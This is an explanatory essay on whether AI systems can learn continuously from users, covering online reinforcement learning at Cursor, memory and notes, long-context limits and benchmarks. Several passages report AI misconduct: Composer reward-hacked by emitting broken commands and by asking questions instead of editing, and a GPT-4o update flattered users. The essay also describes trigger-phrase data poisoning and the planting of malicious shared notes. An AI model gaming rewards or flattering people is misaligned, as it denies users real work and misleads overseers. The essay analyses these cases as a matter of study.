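The most plentiful training signal is the user's text. A developer could train the model to predict the whole transcript, but Patel objects in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that nobody gets better at a job by memorising a transcript of every working day. Only a few things in the transcript are worth learning, and nothing in it marks which ones. An explicit correction is very useful, but most users don't give one. A user who gives up and closes the window may leave the same log as one who got what they wanted.

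Ratings are more direct. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes. But few people rate answers, and their ratings reflect how they felt just after reading. Bad tax advice that sounds confident and kind may well get a thumbs-up months before the penalty arrives.

When users accept or reject each suggestion as they work, the developer gets feedback without asking for it. This can include corrections that users don't report, such as a clerk fixing the date on an invoice before sending it, but only if the developer also makes the software in which the clerk fixes it. The developer still can't tell from an acceptance why the user accepted the suggestion or whether it was any good; programmers, for example, often accept code with bugs in it.

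Checked outcomes, such as a program passing its tests or a customer paying an invoice, come closest to what the user cares about. These results often arrive late, and many never reach the developer. After a long task, the result gives little indication of which step made the difference. A check can also pass for bad reasons, for example because the model deleted a failing test.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

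Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the fullest account of a product that learns from its users within hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor. If the prediction seems likely enough, the editor shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

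Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model sometimes has to suggest nothing. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, appears to have used a separate filter in 2022. A small statistical model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid anything that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid making bad suggestions.

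In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At a 10% chance, the average reward is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

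The update uses a method called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward it earned, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ would take that action. Updating the weights with this formula makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula is correct only if the actions come from the model that the developer is updating, in which case the data is called "on-policy". As soon as the weights change, the old data comes from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new weights to users and collect fresh reactions before the next step. In September 2025 each step took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests.

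The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, then the number of accepted suggestions barely moved:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Nearly all of the gain came from dropping suggestions that people would have rejected. That makes the editor much nicer to use, but it is little to learn from hundreds of millions of requests a day. The result is not evidence that the model became better at programming.

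Patel points out that in every online learning system that has shipped successfully, millions of users teach the model the same thing. The Tab model learns which edits programmers in general accept, but not how one company's billing system works, because one company's sessions contain too little data for a model that learns so inefficiently.

### Learning from whole coding sessions

Cursor then tried the method on a much harder problem. Composer is its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes edits on a user's instructions. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

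1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates an update to all of the model's weights.
4. It runs automated tests to catch any serious loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. These can closely reproduce a computer but not its user, because people are harder to imitate than command lines. Training on real sessions avoids this problem. The short update cycle keeps the data nearly or fully on-policy, and the training needs a lot of data because individual users' reactions are noisy.

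This is the closest any published system comes to Steinhardt's scheme. At human speed, a billion tokens is 3.8 years of experience. If Cursor completed a cycle every five hours around the clock, each billion tokens per cycle would add up to about 18 years of experience a day. Since each cycle uses "billions", the total is probably between 40 and 160 years a day, which is well short of Steinhardt's 2,500 but still a lot for one product.

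The measured gains were small. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced these gains or give margins of error. Gains of this size are useful to a company with many users and might keep accumulating, but they are far smaller than what we would expect from centuries of learning.

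Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. It has to write its commands in an exact format, and Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid command. Composer learned to produce broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken commands as failures.

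The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It started asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. A good agent asks questions when the instructions are unclear, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. The share of sessions with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

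Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real people notice that their work isn't getting done, and developers learn what to fix from each failed attempt. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That conclusion depends largely on the condition being met. Both of Composer's hacks left programmers without the edits they had asked for, so they had reason to complain. A model that learned to please its users would be much harder to catch this way.

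Cursor also still uses simulations. *Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In one type of task, Cursor removes a feature from a working program, has the agent rebuild it, and checks the result with the program's tests. Real sessions seem useful for adjusting how the agent behaves with people, while much of its skill still comes from practice that Cursor sets up in advance.

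### When the users liked the wrong thing

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

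A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total is the main reward plus w times the rating:

| Weight on ratings (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.34 |

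At a weight of 0.2 the ratings do no harm, but above 0.4 training favours flattery. The signals themselves are the same at either weight, so a developer who tested each one separately would find no problem.

OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The model had done well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users who tried the model in an A/B test also liked it. OpenAI relied on these results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

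The problem was obvious by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

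OpenAI trained, reviewed and released this as a single update, not through continuous learning, and people still used a flattering model for several days. On a five-hour cycle, OpenAI would have released about nine more versions between Friday and Sunday, each trained on ratings from people who were enjoying the flattery. Patel's picture of on-the-job learning in 2027 relies heavily on the same signal that misled OpenAI. In it, an AI works alongside someone for a week, and its weights are updated if that person gives it a thumbs-up.

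### Why developers hold updates back

Microsoft's Tay, released in March 2016, was an early warning about chatbots that learn from users. It was supposed to pick up conversation from people on Twitter, but users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever people told it to say, so it's unclear how much Tay had learned. But Transformer raises the same worry about language models that update themselves from feedback, and with shared learning, every copy would pick up the same bad behavior.

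Averaging over a million conversations gives good protection against a few malicious ones for common questions, but not if the attacker uses a rare phrase, because then nearly all the training examples that contain the phrase are the attacker's. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could train a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. A few people with chatbot accounts could write that many conversations in a weekend. The number of documents needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text.

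Training shared weights on customer data also creates a privacy problem. Suppose a firm in Leeds gives an assistant invoices that show what it pays for timber, and a local rival uses the same assistant. If the developer stores the prices in a note attached to the firm's account, it can keep the note from the rival and delete it on request. If it trains the shared weights on the prices, it can't be confident of keeping them from the rival or removing them later.

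Giving each customer a separate model would keep one customer's secrets from reaching another, but full copies are far too expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so copies for a million customers would need 2 million terabytes. Serving them would cost even more, because providers keep costs down by using the same chips, loaded with the same weights, to serve many customers at once.

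LoRA adapters are much smaller than full copies of a model, and Google already lets businesses train them for its Gemini models. Transformer compares the size of one to a short iPhone video. At 100 megabytes each, a million adapters would take up only 100 terabytes, so storage is a weak reason not to personalise models. Better reasons are the shortage of data from each customer and the need to check a million slightly different models.

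Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the obstacles as a problem of trust, since teams also need to be able to audit and undo updates. It suggests that weight-level learning will start in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Cursor fits that description fairly well.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety tests are the hardest part to reconcile with daily updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. At present, its developer trains it, freezes the weights, tests it and releases it, and for months users get exactly the model that passed. If CodeBot keeps learning from its users, it starts to differ from the tested version on its first day. At Davos in January 2026, the computer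 scientist Yejin Choi also said that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that learns after release.

Developers can test small updates too, as Cursor does every five hours. A developer could reject any update that fails, try the rest on a small share of users and keep the previous version ready to restore. Not every update needs the full set of tests. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks and left out the trials with human experts, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier. A developer could likewise decide that a small daily update to a thoroughly tested model needs only the automated tests.

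This is a good reply, and it's probably sufficient for a coding assistant, since a bad version of Composer wastes a few hours of programmers' time. But the reply has two weaknesses for general-purpose models. The first is that tests only find problems somebody thought to look for, as OpenAI discovered.

The second is slow drift. Anthropic checks its models for misleading behaviour with about 4,100 simulated sessions. If a model misleads people in 5% of them, chance alone will typically move the result by about a third of a percentage point between runs. If each day's update then raises the true rate by 0.05 points, no daily comparison will detect it, and after 100 days the rate will have doubled to 10%. The developer can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed one from months earlier as well as with yesterday's. It also needs to repeat the slow, expensive tests from time to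 time, even when no single update seems to call for them.

Gating makes frequent updates much safer, but not as safe as leaving the model frozen. How much that matters depends on how much harm a failure would do, which is much greater for a model that a billion people ask about their health than for one that completes lines of code.

### Whether any frontier model learns continuously

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence of a general-purpose frontier model whose weights change continuously in response to what users do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no frontier model can do this. Shopify's *Sidekick's continual learning loop* describes how the e-commerce company updates its assistant for merchants instead. The frontier model stays frozen, and the company puts lessons from mistakes into the prompts, stored examples and code around it.

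The absence of a known case is only moderate evidence that none exists. AI companies rarely describe what they do with their logs, and a developer could make small weekly changes to a chatbot without announcing them. But a system that learned quickly and well from a billion users would be harder to hide, and its owner would have strong reason to publicize it.

Outside language models, continual updating is an old practice. Transformer mentions the algorithms that choose posts on social media, which adapt to people's interests in real time. In 2022, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a recommendation system that sent some of its updated weights to its servers at intervals of minutes. The engineering that Premise 6 requires is therefore quite feasible. Recommendation systems also have a signal for every post they show, because people either watch or scroll on. Their results are a reason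 for concern about training a general assistant on the same kind of feedback.

Researchers are still working on models that change themselves more freely. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but this is still a goal. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to approve each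 new version before anyone uses it.

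## Learning from context and written memory

When the clerk in Leeds corrects the date on an invoice, the assistant can use the correction within seconds, because it only has to read the new date. Today's products depend heavily on this kind of learning, since their weights rarely change between releases. How much a system can learn this way depends on how well the model learns from what it reads and how much it can read at once.

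### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is nearly absent from the web, so language models learn almost nothing about it in training. But it has a dictionary and a 500-page grammar, which the linguist Eline Visser published in 2022. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned these materials into a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They put parts of the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences into a model's input and asked it to translate new sentences.

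They scored the results with chrF, which compares the short runs of letters in a translation with those in a reference translation and gives a score out of 100. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, list the scores for English into Kalamang. Tanzer's team got 45.8 from a model whose context window was too small for the whole book. A human linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had room for the entire grammar, scored 59.1. (The materials are long even in reduced form. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a selection of chapters totalling about 100,000 tokens, with the word list and 375 sentence pairs, doesn't fit in the context window of Meta's Llama 3 models.)

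A model matched a human learner after reading one book, with no change to its weights. However, the comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each translation direction had only 50 short, easy test sentences, and that the human may have learned from the test sentences along the way.

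Aycock and colleagues also tested which parts of the book had helped by giving its translated examples and its grammar explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. Their scores use chrF++, a stricter version of chrF that also compares whole words, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

| Text in the input | Length (words and punctuation marks) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
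|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations take up four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples barely improved the translations. The share of the test's vocabulary that appeared somewhere in the input predicted the scores well. The model seems to have translated mainly by finding familiar words and similar sentences, and Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that it used the grammar lessons to translate. It could use grammatical information in other tasks, however. It got better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when the researchers gave it the examples and a standardised description of the language's features, such as its word order.

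Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little text online. They had a 373-page grammar and 2,001 translated sentences from it. The sentences again helped most. The grammar was better than nothing but couldn't replace them. Human judges found that the models were better at conveying a sentence's meaning than at producing natural Kanuri.

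If office work is similar, a firm's assistant would learn more from twenty good invoices than from a long manual on writing them.

Aycock and colleagues also tried changing weights, by training a translation model with 1.3 billion weights on the book's sentences, which took an hour on one chip. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, though it did worse in the other direction. Fine-tuning Gemini itself on those sentences left it 6 to 12 points behind both the small model and Gemini with the sentences in its input. This agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found for facts about invented celebrities.

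### What a long input costs

A model uses its input through a mechanism called attention. In each layer of the network, every token gets a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the information the token can pass on. The newest token also gets a query. The model compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes most of its information from the values whose keys match best.

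To avoid recalculating the keys and values for each new token, the model stores them. The memory this takes is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 is for keys and values, and a head is one of several sets that a layer keeps. Meta has published the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B: 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes a number, each token takes

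2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A million tokens would therefore take 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the model's weights. This figure is an extrapolation from the design, since Llama 3.1 accepts only 128,000 tokens. All users can share one set of weights, but each separate conversation needs its own storage. Newer designs use less. DeepSeek-V3 compresses each token's keys and values to 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 gigabytes for a million tokens.

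Computation also grows with the length of the input. Llama 3.1 70B uses about 140 billion operations per token to apply its weights, however long the input is. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. It matches the operations used to apply the weights at an input of about 53,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it takes 19 times as many. Doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the attention computation needed to read all of it.

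Six months of office work would fill the context window of OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 between 7 and 30 times. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from Artificial Analysis, gives that window as 1 million tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, the human speed used in Steinhardt's estimate, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens and 125 working days come to 30 million. If the worker spends only a quarter of the day reading, writing or talking, the total is 7.5 million, not counting anything on the screen that isn't text.

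Thirty million tokens of text take up about 125 megabytes, which fits on any phone. Llama 3.1 70B's keys and values for the same text would take up nearly 10 terabytes. It is therefore easy to store everything an assistant has experienced, but hard to have the model take account of it all at once.

### What gets worse as inputs grow

The newest models are very good at finding a particular fact in a long input. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model has to find one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of up to a million.

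A few months earlier, this was still a serious weakness. In May, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *ATLAS* on seven abilities at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, along with some long-document tests of fixed length. A typical model's average score was 24.3% lower over all lengths up to 1 million tokens than over lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%. Some of the steepest declines were in models whose context windows were too short for the longest inputs, since the testers had to cut the middle out of those inputs.

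The decline depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding information fell from 88 to 47 when the average included the longer inputs. But the model scored 98 on in-context learning, which here meant reading many labelled examples and then labelling a new case.

Models that companies run on their own hardware have tended to do worse. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Many models also made up answers more often when asked about things that weren't in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B did so 42% of the time with the shorter input and 54% with the longer one.

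A worker has to draw inferences from experience as well as recall facts. An assistant that has seen six months of a manager's edits should be able to guess what she will change in the next draft, even though no single edit contains the answer. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) call this pattern learning in *LEAPS*. In one of their tests, a model reads a long record of rock-paper-scissors games and predicts how the players will behave. In others, it learns how a conference chair ranks papers, or which move a particular chess player would make in a new position. Other tests cover state tracking, such as following balls under cups while someone swaps the cups.

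In October 2026 they reported results for 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models were nearly perfect at recall. On three of the state-tracking tests, they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. Many also barely beat the baselines at forecasting, though market movements are hard for anyone to predict.

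The effect of input length matters most for learning on the job. Some models got better at learning patterns as inputs grew from 8,000 tokens, but then got worse, even though more observations should make a pattern easier to learn. By 128,000 tokens, some scores in *LEAPS* had fallen by as much as 80%. A system that learns only by accumulating experience in its context could therefore get worse at its job after a certain point.

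Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking problems with code, but a working agent could write a short program to track the cups. Code wouldn't help much with the manager's edits, because the agent would have to notice the pattern before it could write a program for it.

Other designs can take in far more text. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that selects the relevant parts of a huge memory instead of attending to everything. Its score on answering questions fell by only 8.8% as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, while the score of the ordinary 4-billion-weight model it was built on had collapsed by the time the memory reached 512,000 tokens. A hundred million tokens would hold more than a year and a half of office work, even at the higher estimate. But answering questions mostly requires finding the right passage, so the test doesn't establish that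 the design can learn patterns from everything in its memory.

### Turning work into notes

Because a full history is too long and models use long inputs imperfectly, most products save a small part of it as written memory. For the firm in Leeds, this could work as follows:

1. The software records the conversation in which the clerk corrects the invoice.
2. During or after the conversation, a model writes a short note: "This firm puts the day first in dates and the order number above the address."
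3. The software files the note under the firm's account, often with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can find related text that uses different words.
4. When the clerk asks for another invoice, the software or the model searches the notes for relevant ones.
5. The software puts the best matches into the context window before the model answers.

Each step can lose the lesson. The model might write only that the firm "prefers British formatting" and leave out the order number. The search might return ten notes about payment terms instead of the relevant one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it functional forgetting when an old note remains in storage but ranks so low in the search results that the model never sees it. Notes can also go out of date, and somebody has to notice when the firm changes its template.

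Compaction applies the same idea within a single long task. When an agent's history approaches the limit of its context window, the software has the model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary and the most recent messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex both do this automatically. The summary can leave out something that matters later. In a 2026 experiment by Oliver Zahn and Simran Chana, compaction lost 60% of the facts in memory and sometimes silently dropped instructions about what the agent must not do.

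However, retaining the right information can greatly improve a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by experimenting. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's default software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. The weights were the same in both cases.

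Skill files store procedures. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 as folders that contain written instructions and sometimes examples or small programs. The model initially sees only a name and a one-line description of each skill, and opens the full instructions when a task needs them. If each description takes 100 tokens, listing 200 skills takes 20,000 tokens. Anthropic later published the format as an open standard, and OpenAI's Codex can use it too.

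The main chatbots also have memory features for personal details and preferences. Since April 2025, ChatGPT can use both users' past chats and a list of saved memories, which users can view and delete. Claude keeps a summary of earlier conversations that users can read and edit, with a separate summary for each project. Google's Gemini began using past chats by default in August 2025, though users can turn this off. These memories belong to one user's account, so one copy can continue where another left off with the same person, but lessons from one customer don't carry over to the next.

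### Notes that many copies share

If many copies read the same notes, one copy's experience can help all of them without a weight update. This is a weaker form of shared learning, because the copies share only what somebody managed to put into words.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a store in July, one made by their employer, The Memory Company. The test had 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, in which an agent had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents and then make the right changes to the customer's account. GPT-5.2 played the customers. A task counted as a success if the bank's database ended up exactly as it should.

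Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. After each attempt, an agent with memory wrote a note in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, it knew only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. An agent without memory could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Finally, Tablan and colleagues froze the notes that each model had written from corrections and gave them to the other model.

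| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes based on success or failure only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Notes based on corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The figures are averages over all four attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections solved 26 of the 97 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth.

Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, and even beat Claude working without memory. Although Mistral solved far fewer tasks, Claude also gained from its notes, because Mistral had solved some tasks that Claude hadn't. Averaging weights could not have produced these gains, since the two models have different weights and come from different companies. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no notes.

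The agents seem to have learned more about these 97 cases than about banking in general. The same tasks came up four times, and the corrections contained the solutions. Tablan and colleagues reply, fairly, that the agent still had to recognise each situation in a fresh conversation with a customer who behaved a little differently. But in the first round, an agent with memory did about as well overall as one without, even though by the last tasks its memory held notes from nearly all the others. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. The notes helped when a case came back, which is useful for a support desk, but they didn't make the agent noticeably better at new cases.

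The results also come from one run per condition, and the feedback was always correct. A real bank would have the same problem with premise 5 that Cursor and OpenAI had, because late, missing or misleading feedback leads to bad notes just as it leads to bad weight updates.

Notes can interfere with each other too. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair programs with nine kinds of bug. After practising on one kind, the agent could write a 360-character skill, which the researchers tested before accepting. An agent that never updated its memory scored 0.775 on average. Supplying an accepted skill on all nine kinds of bug lowered the score to 0.713, even though the skill had helped with the kind it was written for. Supplying it only for that kind raised the score to 0.816.

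This resembles what happens when a weight update for one task damages another, but it's much easier to fix. The clerks in Leeds and Ohio who want opposite date formats can each have a note, and the software only has to give each firm the right one, whereas averaging their gradients would produce a single update for both. In Cheng's experiment, though, every task came with a label for its kind of bug. A real assistant would have to work out which notes apply without such labels.

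### Sharing text compared with sharing weights

| | Shared text | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Available to every copy seconds after someone saves it | Hours for Cursor's products, months for general-purpose models |
| Capacity | Unlimited storage, but the model can read only about 4 megabytes at once with a million-token window | About 2 terabytes for a trillion weights, all available at once |
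| Inspection | A person can read a note and check where it came from | Nobody can reliably read a particular lesson from the weights |
| Reversal | Delete or correct the note | Restore an old version, which also removes everything learned since |

Text is clearly better for facts and rules that change often. If a bank raises a fee on Tuesday morning, one corrected note can reach every copy by lunchtime, whereas retraining would still require a way to remove the old fee from the model. Text also satisfies premise 6 almost completely. A deleted note's content may survive in a summary or another note, but a developer can at least search for those.

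The speed of shared notes creates a security risk. Anyone who gets a false or malicious note into a shared store can influence every copy that reads it, without waiting for a training run. The Memory Company's system screens new notes for harmful content and accepts them only after an attempt has ended. A company could also have a person approve important notes, which isn't possible for individual weight changes.

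Text also takes compute every time a model uses it. If a million copies each load a 2,000-token skill file 100 times a day, they read an extra 200 billion tokens, more than a quarter of what they would process in a day at human speed. Providers can avoid much of this computation by calculating the keys and values for a shared file once and reusing them. A developer can also distill a lesson that every copy needs into the weights.

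The bigger problem is volume. If a million copies each saved one 50-token note a day, the store would grow by 50 million tokens daily, enough to fill 50 context windows of a million tokens each. No copy could read all the notes. Another model could condense them, but each round of condensing would lose some detail. Hinton's point about bandwidth applies because the copies would be limited to exchanging sentences, as people are, although they read far faster.

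Some skills are very hard to put into words. A careful reader of a chess champion's excellent book will still lose to her, because most of her strength comes from recognising positions and very little from rules she could state. AlphaZero learned that kind of recognition by changing its weights over a huge number of games. Patel doubts that notes can capture what an employee picks up in six months on the job. They can probably capture a lot of it for work that consists mostly of looking up the right procedure. For work that depends on judgement, the copies would need either new weights or a much better ability to learn patterns from long inputs than *LEAPS* found in 2026.

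## Do current agents improve with experience?

Most benchmarks clear a system's memory after every task and average the scores. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in the write-up of a 2026 conference talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence*, that this measures what a model can do from a fresh start but not how much it learns. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks in December may have learned a great deal since January, or it may have been that good on its first day, and most benchmarks wouldn't show which.

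Asawa argues that a useful test of whether a model learns from experience needs tasks the model can't already do well, something hidden that all the tasks share, and feedback that helps the model find it. Giving a model ordinary test questions one after another isn't enough. Answering one competition mathematics question teaches it very little about the next, so a strong model can do well on all of them without learning anything.

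### Subtracting what the system could already do

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, published a benchmark built this way in June 2026. In CL-Bench, as they call it, each system goes through the same tasks in two ways. In one it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts every task with nothing. The gain on task t is the difference in reward:

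gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(without experience)

If a task is easy for a particular system, both rewards are high and the subtraction removes the effect. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, the researchers divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here are two invented systems on a task where the highest possible reward is 1:

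| System | Reward without experience | Reward with experience | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 10% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 30% |

System B learned much more, but A still performs better, so CL-Bench reports reward as well as gain. The normalised figure also becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. If A had started at 0.96, the same improvement of 0.02 would have counted as 50%.

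### Six jobs with something to discover

CL-Bench has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task for realism and checked that a system with memory should improve on it. The last column of the table below gives the best system's normalised gain, calculated from the published totals.

| Task | Sequence | What a learner could discover | Gain of the best system |
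|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 years at a furniture retailer | How demand grows for each kind of product and shop | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | How the database stores its information | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing software | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code and tests are | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 sets of patient data | Which traits predict survival across studies | 7% |
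| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

The database task is the easiest to picture. An agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews, such as how many electronics reviews came from verified buyers. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

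reward = 1 − queries used / 15

An agent that uses six queries to learn the layout earns 0.6. If it remembers the layout and needs only one query next time, it earns 0.93.

After question 20, the database changes. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that relies on its memory can keep using the old column without getting an error, and its answers will be wrong. It has to notice the change and relearn the affected parts while keeping what it knows about the rest.

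### Plain context came out ahead

Asawa and colleagues compared six ways of carrying experience forward without changing the model's weights. The simplest, in-context learning, keeps the whole history in the model's input. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex each keep a single conversation and compact it when it gets too long.

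| Method | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
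| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

(Normalised reward is measured from GPT-5.4's score without experience, so a negative figure means a system did worse than that.)

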